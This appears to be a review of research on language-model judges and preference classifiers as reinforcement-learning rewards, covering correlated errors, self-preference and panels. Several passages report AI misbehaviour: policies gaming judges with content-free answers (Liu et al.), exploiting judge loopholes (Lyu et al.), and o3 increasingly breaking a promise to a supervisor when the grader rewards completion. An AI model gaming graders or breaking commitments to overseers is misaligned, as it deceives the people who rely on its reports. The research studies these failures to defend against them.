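The two accurate judges that share 8 of their 10 errors would have a lower CAPA if they answered ten-option questions, always with full confidence, and chose the same wrong option in only 4 of those 8 cases. Observed agreement would be 0.92, expected agreement would be 0.81, and CAPA would be 0.58 instead of 0.78. A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would.

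### Judges give similar models higher scores

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test 9 judges on the answers of 39 models. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, and all make sense without the answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

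All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this preference is deserved, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable too. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma models. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

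The likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment, so it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. The study can't prove this, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's capability.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers chosen by 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random picks would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which have more options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

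Models can easily match more often than random picking would predict, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But these tempting mistakes are the ones that matter for grading, because the policy is likely to write them and the judge is likely to accept them. Two models matched more often when they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the analysis accounted for developer and architecture.

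Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, marking correct answers wrong when these differed from their own. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since a judge that reads an answer and its reasoning can do better than this. Still, a policy that has become more accurate than its judge on some subject could lose reward for correct answers.

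More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

The most recent figures come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three judges were 91 to 93% accurate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight judges averaged only 66% accuracy, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

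Wrong labels can inflate such figures, especially for accurate judges. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and several judges otherwise make independent errors on about 5% of items. When the judges answer the mislabelled items correctly, the benchmark marks them all wrong. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.36, even though their real errors are independent. This is a concern for RewardBench 2 because language models supplied some of its labels. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random, the correlation among their small judges barely changed, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels could hardly affect it.

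Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the models that labelled their data. They improved more on tasks where the two models had been less similar beforehand (the correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the models). The larger models were imitating labels, not maximising a reward, but a judge should likewise be able to correct only the mistakes that it doesn't make itself.

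### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. Several studies from 2026 separate these explanations by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

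Counting how often each model preferred its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, and its bias was a moderate 0.97 places. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons but still ranked it higher than the other judges did.

Neither a rubric nor anonymity removed the bias. Without a rubric, it was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text rather than to the model's name.

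The rubric scores were less consistent than the ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This matters because reinforcement learning often uses scores. The study can't show which judge was right about an answer because the doctors' review was incomplete.

The preference extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges and answers from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, and no judge saw its own answers. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all. The Yi judge treated weak Yi answers as average ones, giving them 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them only 42.1%. This bias isn't visible in the Yi judge's scores alone, because it gave the other families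 almost exactly the same support on average.

By this measure, every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Two people also labelled a sample of the pairs without knowing which models wrote them. On the pairs where they agreed, accounting for their verdicts didn't reduce the preference.

Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%.

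Other methods show a less uniform bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when both answers came from other models. Of 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, at 31 percentage points in its own favour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 23 points against.

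This method relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equally good, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If they undervalue a strength of a judge's own answers, the judge will look biased for scoring it higher. Yang and colleagues also had strongly biased judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the overall winner. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

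*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared how often three judges failed each of seven models on child-safety prompts and found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own model family. But in a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts, the odds that a judge called a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family. Differences between the models were much larger, so this bias barely affected their ranking.

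A uniform preference of this kind matters less in training than in a comparison of models, because GRPO cancels out a bonus that every answer in a group receives. The preference causes harm when it varies within the group. For instance, a judge that rewards familiar wording will score an answer in the policy's most typical phrasing above an equally good answer in a less typical style. None of these studies measured that variation, so they can't show how much self-preference distorts a reward signal.

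### Is a classifier more independent?

A preference classifier could make different errors from a judge because it gives a number without writing out any reasoning, and because its standard comes from people's choices. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested something close to the first reason. They studied two *typed classifiers*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which take a question and a fixed list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer without any text.

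They compared each classifier with three inexpensive language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges and classifiers applied the same criteria to nine sets of human-labelled material, including chemistry answers, medical chats, learners' essays and dialogue. The sets required 5,003 verdicts in total. Two needed only yes-or-no verdicts, and the other seven mostly used graded scales.

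| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate than a judge, of 27 comparisons | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly less accurate | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of the judges, as a multiple of the classifier's | 29 to 325 | 32 to 357 |
| Time the judges took, as a multiple of the classifier's | 30 to 220 | 6 to 42 |
| Judges' verdicts that repeated the classifier's most confident errors | 96.0% | 86.5% |
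| The same, if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |

These multiples are for judges that assessed one criterion at a time. Giving the judges a whole rubric at once lowered their cost to 16 to 200 times the classifiers' cost. Jev's run over all nine sets cost about six cents.

For the last two rows, Rao and Callison-Burch took each classifier's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded sets, 84 in all. Three judges gave 252 verdicts on these, and 242 repeated Jev's wrong answer. The figure for independent errors is how often the same judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. This is a stricter baseline than simple chance, because a judge's general habit of marking low raises the expected figure as well as the observed one.

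More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. Across all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones, the judges repeated its answer more often than expected on every graded set, by 9 percentage points on the essays and 19 to 34 on the other six. But they repeated the Decider's confident errors on the essays no more often than expected.

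Such a large overlap limits the gain from combining the two kinds of grader. In a *cascade*, a cheap classifier grades everything and passes only its uncertain cases to a judge. This improves on the judge alone only if the classifier keeps some cases that it gets right and the judge would have got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from their recorded verdicts. Even when they used the correct labels to choose the confidence threshold, a cascade starting with Jev beat the best single grader by at most 2.0 points, and one starting with the Decider by at most 1.7. Letting the judges reason for longer raised Jev's best gain to 2.7. Cascades were more useful for saving money, matching the best judge for less than half its cost on most of the sets.

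Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. People put 36.3% of the essay ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the judges put at most 4.2% there. The human raters were given each benchmark's original instructions and the models were given rewritten criteria, so the raters may have followed conventions missing from the models' criteria. The comparison figure allows for a general tendency to give low ratings, but not for a convention that applies only to certain items. The raters also often disagreed with one another, and on the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where they did.

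The study also doesn't test the second reason for independence, because neither model is a preference classifier. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen language model whose training data included human ratings and an unstated number of examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the judges. A preference classifier has such a link if it was trained on a judge's verdicts, as the Tülu classifier was on GPT-4o's, but not if it was trained only on human choices.

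The results therefore suggest that a grader does not become independent by returning a number instead of text. Whether human labels make it independent probably depends on how well they cover the policy's mistakes. Building the classifier from a model of the same lineage as the policy helped in Malik and colleagues' training runs, but it could add to the errors the two share.

A developer can test directly whether a grader shares the policy's errors by collecting the policy's wrong answers on questions with known answers and counting how many the grader accepts. Agreement between a classifier and a judge is only indirect evidence, because the two could share errors with each other while erring independently of the policy.

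### Other families, panels and reference answers

Using a judge from a different family avoids family preference, but many shared errors remain. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, where the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

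Judges' errors overlapped less when the judges differed in capability than when they came from different model families. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small judges were wrong about a third of the time, so replacing a leading judge with one of them would reduce shared errors but increase the total number of errors.

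A panel tries to get the benefit of several judges by taking a majority vote. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

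| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% (best judge 71.8%) |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% (best judge 95.5%) |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | Higher than any single judge |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% (average judge 92%) |
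| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% (average judge 78%) |

The effective number of independent judges describes how much information a panel's votes contain, but it doesn't predict accuracy. The mixed panel of 11 had a higher effective number than the panel of three leading judges but was slightly less accurate on these RewardBench 2 pairs. On a set of safety comparisons where the leading judges were much weaker, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

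Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake. Weighting the votes by accuracy or combining them with a standard statistical method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. A panel can still reduce the effect of one judge's preference for its own answers. But in training it multiplies the compute needed for every score, and the policy can still learn any mistake that most of the panel accepts.

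Reference answers address the cause more directly. A judge that can't determine whether smell is a reliable test can still check whether an answer matches a reference that describes smell as unreliable. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure each judge's errors separately for every model it evaluates. However, if a language model writes the reference, as when developers generate rubrics automatically, any mistake in it becomes part of the standard. There may also be no single reference answer for a task such as writing a letter of condolence.

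Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. The comparison is biased in people's favour because the correct answer was whatever most of the human raters chose, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. In one of their tests, 100 labelled examples were enough to choose a voting rule for new data, and the rule chosen was always a plain majority vote. However, Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of trusted human labels needed.

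## Training experiments with each kind of signal

The most direct way to compare two graders is to train the same policy against each one and see which resulting policy is better. Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs showed that a grader's benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. But researchers still have to evaluate the trained policies, and most use another language model, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

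### The same labels in two forms

In Wang and colleagues' *RRC* study, the generative reward model ranked answers better than the preference classifier, but it lost most of that lead when the two were used to train a policy. Both started from the same language model and learned from the same 40,500 human comparisons. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter reward models. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned before answering and wrote eight answers to each prompt. A language model scored the answers on the first three tests, and the last two tests have answer keys.

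| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard V2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Preference classifier | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative model, probability of its verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative model, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, wins against fixed answers | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
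| Same, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

With the usual probability reward, the policy trained with the generative model scored 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained with the classifier, but slightly lower on both tests with answer keys.

Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between what the model learned and what training needs. A reward should put answers in the right order, and a bigger gap in quality should produce a bigger gap in reward. The probability of a verdict measures how sure the model is, not how much better the answer is. A model can be almost certain that one answer is slightly better than another, so a slightly better answer and a far better one can both earn a reward close to 1.

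Their fix is to count each answer's wins, either against the other answers in the group or against eight fixed answers, called anchors, from a frozen reference policy. The often-quoted improvement from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 comes from using both anchors and voting. Anchors alone reach 39.4%. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons per prompt, or 512 with eight votes each, while a classifier scores the group in eight quick calls.

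Counting wins within a group measures margins less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. If the verdicts are consistent, the eight answers' win counts always run from 7 down to 0, whether the best answer is far better than the rest or barely better. GRPO then produces the same eight advantages, from +1.53 to −1.53. Comparing answers with anchors gives more information about margins, because two answers that beat the same number of anchors get the same reward. But even the within-group version beat the probability reward on all five tests, so ranking answers reliably may matter more than measuring the gaps between them accurately.

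The comparison with the classifier is not quite like for like. Only the generative model trained on the human annotators' explanations of their choices. No baseline converted the classifier's scores into ranks, so some of the benefit might be available to classifiers too. The answer-key tests are the most trustworthy results because no judge scored them. On MATH-500, the best ranking method beat the classifier by 6.6 points, and by 5.8 points in a separate experiment with a Qwen policy and smaller reward models.

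### Judges that reason, and a gold grader that failed

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasoning protects against overoptimisation. They used Gao and colleagues' design, in which the scores of a more capable model are treated as correct. Their gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.

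They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score immediately, so they work much like a classifier fitted to another model's verdicts. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning as well as its score, then went through a round of reinforcement learning, mostly to stop them producing badly formatted output. Each judge provided the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Running a reasoning judge took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy did.

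Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum with the judge that trained them. The gold grader's scores for the same policies varied much more. Agreement in this table is corrected for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold grader | Gold grader's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
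| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rise slowly, then steeply |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rise slowly, then steeply |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitating the gold grader | 86.0 | Peak, then fall |

With larger non-reasoning judges, the gold grader's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A penalty on distance from the starting policy, tried at four strengths with the largest of these judges, didn't prevent the fall either. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold grader slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet it trained policies that the gold grader scored far higher. On these figures alone, reasoning appears to solve overoptimisation.

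When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that after about 700 to 1,000 steps, when the gold scores began to climb steeply, the Llama policy had learned to write answers that had no content but that the gold grader accepted. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits worth changing, the policy's output contained no essay, yet gpt-oss-120b gave it a 9. The policy did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected.

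The gold grader's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers crafted to earn high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this specific behaviour, but the gold grader still missed it. The same behaviour also misled GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3.

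So the gold scores in the table are not a reliable measure of quality. The reasoning judges had copied the gold grader's reasoning and probably its weaknesses, so an answer that fooled the judge also fooled the gold grader. Judges that hadn't copied the reasoning had more flaws of their own, which the gold grader could catch. The other results fit this explanation. Judges that imitated longer reasoning trained policies with higher gold scores, and a Qwen3-4B judge that was prompted to reason but never fine-tuned on the gold grader's output produced only a small improvement.

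The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges train better policies. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but without human ratings we can't tell how much. The experiment does show that a gold grader can fail in the same way as the judge it is supposed to check, and the risk is greatest when the judge learned from that grader. Wang and colleagues' policies show no sign of anything so extreme, since their Arena-Hard V2 scores never exceeded 11.2%.

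### Rubric verdicts as the reward

Liu and colleagues gave their largest non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, but the policies exploited the judge just as they had without rubrics. A rubric ought to have helped, because an answer without content can't explain, for example, why reheating rice doesn't destroy a toxin. The gold grader wrote the rubrics, and the judge received them both in its own training and while scoring the policy. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untuned judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 after fine-tuning.

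This is close to a test of whether rubrics can make up for the weaknesses of a classifier-like grader, but the judge still gave a single overall score, which might not have reflected every criterion. A fairer test would collect a separate verdict on each criterion and compare the result with a preference classifier trained for the same task. Zhang and colleagues' study of judgment quality collected separate verdicts but didn't include a classifier. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, using rubric verdicts from either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge or gpt-oss-20b, and varied how the judge gave its verdicts. Their results can therefore show which ways of using rubrics work best, but not whether rubrics are a better signal than a classifier.

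| Change to the judge | Effect on the trained policies | Effect on judgment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rates each criterion 0–10 instead of True or False | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | No consistent gain |
| Gives its verdict before its critique | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 settings | Highest in 5 of 8 settings |
| Assesses all criteria in one call | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

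The judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training diverged most when it gave ratings. Switching gpt-oss-20b from True or False verdicts to ratings made it less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The gains averaged about one point out of 100, and several were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

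Ties are the likely reason. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the scores give training no signal about which of those six is best. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. This matches Razin and colleagues' result that a grader must separate a policy's answers as well as rank them correctly. Ties partly explain why assessing all the criteria together did worse, since it increased ties in seven of eight settings. The small judge also became more lenient when given the whole rubric at once, mostly on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list.

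The result on critiques contradicts Wahi's experience that a judge of code was more accurate when it explained first. The benefit of giving the verdict first was clearest with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. If so, the best order depends on the judge, and a developer would have to test both.

These findings also rest on scores from a language model. The final evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which accepted answers without content in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Here it checked specific criteria, which is harder to fake, and the gains were too modest to suggest a similar exploit. Still, the advantage of ratings was most consistent when the training judge was gpt-oss-20b, a model from the same family as the evaluator.

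Zhang and colleagues also used judges without training the policy. Using a judge to pick the best of 4 answers raised the rubric score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and picking from 40 raised it by 17.2. A classifier can also pick answers, with less compute, but only a grader that writes text can give the policy feedback on what to fix. One round of written feedback and revision improved the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

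### People as the final measure

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. One method took its reward from a judge that was shown the real human reply and scored how well the model's version matched its meaning and covered its information. The other method had no judge and trained the model to make the real replies more probable. They tried both methods with and without letting the model reason first, and had people make the final comparison.

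Two annotators then chose between the model's reply and the real one for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. A model whose replies were as good as real ones would win half the time. The table also shows the average log-probability each model gave to real replies, where a figure closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Comparisons won |
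|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, with or without reasoning, while the model got worse at the task. The model wrote long, overly agreeable replies full of details that scored well but that no one would say in conversation. Reasoning made this worse because it helped the model raise whatever score it was trained on.

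A reference answer is supposed to protect against shared errors, but it didn't help here because the criteria covered only meaning and completeness, while the annotators were choosing the more natural reply. Gandhi and colleagues had tried adding a criterion for style but dropped it when the judge's ratings agreed poorly with human ones. A classifier fitted to people's choices might have an advantage on this kind of task, but the experiment didn't include one. The judge was also weak. It was the same 3-billion-parameter model that the policy started from, and a stronger one might have done better.

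### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that in small experiments a simple calculation made before training predicts well which of a judge's flaws a policy will find. They used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the reward came from a judge that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. They studied 14 types of answer that have no content but that some judges mark as correct.

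Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. The number of times this happens in each training step is the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

The policy wrote 256 answers per step in these experiments. At that rate, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 3% of answers and gets past the judge only 40% of the time earns about 3.1. A developer who tested only the judge would worry about the first pattern, but the policy should exploit the second one first.

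Without added training, the policy almost never wrote such answers, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matching any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns, in varying amounts, to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and measured how often the policy then produced each one. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time until the policy exploited it.

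The judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a version of another that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. This follows from GRPO's formula, which scores each answer relative to its group and so gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when acceptance is rare. On hard problems, the exploited judges accepted about a fifth of all answers, and an accepted answer received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. For a pattern to spread, the judge must also accept it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Neither pattern in the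 example above would spread on the easy problems, because both would receive less reward than an honest attempt.

Fixing one flaw at a time achieved little. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule and recorded a prediction of which pattern the policy would exploit first. Three of the predictions were correct. When the blocked pattern was the one the policy had previously exploited first, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure also describes only the start of training. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first one.

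One of the seven judges was xVerify, a small model trained specifically to decide whether an answer matches a reference. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. This supports training a grader for a narrow task over prompting a general model, though xVerify needs a reference answer and is not a preference classifier.

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the judges were about as small. A developer could still do the same audit on a larger scale, since 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what one run generates, were enough to measure how often the policy wrote each pattern. But an audit can cover only patterns that somebody has thought of. Nobody planted the behaviour that Liu and colleagues' policies learned, and it emerged only after hundreds of steps.

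### Asking a judge when the classifier is unsure

If classifiers cost less to run and judges handle unfamiliar answers better, a developer might use a classifier for most answers and a judge for the rest. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a reward signal this way in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their classifier takes two answers together and estimates the difference in quality. When its uncertainty passes a threshold, a strong judge that reasons in writing decides instead.

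The method depends on separating two kinds of uncertainty. A classifier may be uncertain because people disagree about similar pairs, in which case a judge has little to add, or because its training data contained nothing similar, in which case a judge with broader knowledge could help. Xu and colleagues measure only the second kind. Their classifier divides its estimate by a factor that starts at 1 and grows as the pair gets further from the training data, and they use that factor to decide whether to call the judge. The classifier's accuracy fell as the factor rose, and the factor was higher on two benchmarks than on the classifier's training data.

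They chose a pairwise classifier because an ordinary one's scores have no fixed level, which makes this kind of doubt hard to measure. Training needs only the differences between scores:

advantage of an answer = average of (its score − another answer's score) over the other answers in the group

With the same number of judge calls, sending the judge the pairs the classifier was uncertain about improved both accuracy and the trained policies compared with sending random pairs. Random selection is a weak baseline, but the result shows that the classifier's uncertainty contains useful information.

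The cascades in the previous section gained little because the judges repeated most of the classifiers' confident errors. Measuring how far an answer is from the training data could catch some errors that ordinary confidence misses, since a policy that discovers a new kind of answer is producing something unlike that data. The judge would still have to reject the answer, and Liu and colleagues' results show that even a strong judge may not.

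Passing cases from a judge to a person is harder, because the judge must recognise when it is uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model learns well-calibrated uncertainty automatically when it trains on the target labels with a suitable loss, such as the one used for classifiers. A judge made from a general language model has no such guarantee, and language models report their own uncertainty unreliably. A generative reward model trained on preference labels falls in between. Zhu and colleagues' CAMEL model gives an immediate verdict and reflects only if its odds in favour of that verdict are below about 150 to 1. This selective reflection raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 74.8% to 81.9%, and reflecting every time raised it to 84.2%. They tested CAMEL only on benchmarks, so its value as a training reward is unknown.

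### Policies that aim at the grader

Besides giving answers that score higher than they deserve, a policy can give good answers for the wrong reason, because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can detect this from the policy's behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* and found a way to measure it, which they describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study is a collaboration between Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI.

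In one experiment, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about how graders work. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, what they learned about the grader must be affecting what they do. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might recognise the test.

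The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
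| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties that didn't include the grader, the model's behaviour changed little over the run. A separate model that had learned to cheat on tests was more sensitive to the grader's preferences, with an average shift of 86 points compared with 33 for the original.

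The study's definition of a grader covers both judges and classifiers, and it didn't compare the two. A written rubric might be easier for a policy to infer and reason about than a classifier's learned preferences, but that is a guess. The results raise a concern about one of the main advantages of judges, which is that a developer can correct them by editing a sentence. In the late version of o3, honesty depended heavily on what the documents said the grader rewarded. If a policy like that behaves better after a developer fixes the rubric, it may only have learned the new rule, and it could stop following the rule when it predicts that no grader will check.

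## Reward signals in deployed systems and the errors found in them

Researchers who run training experiments report which grader they used, because they are testing it. Companies that sell access to models disclose much less. Their publications show that large developers mix several reward signals, often within one training run, so outsiders can rarely trace a model's behaviour to any one signal.

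### What developers say they use

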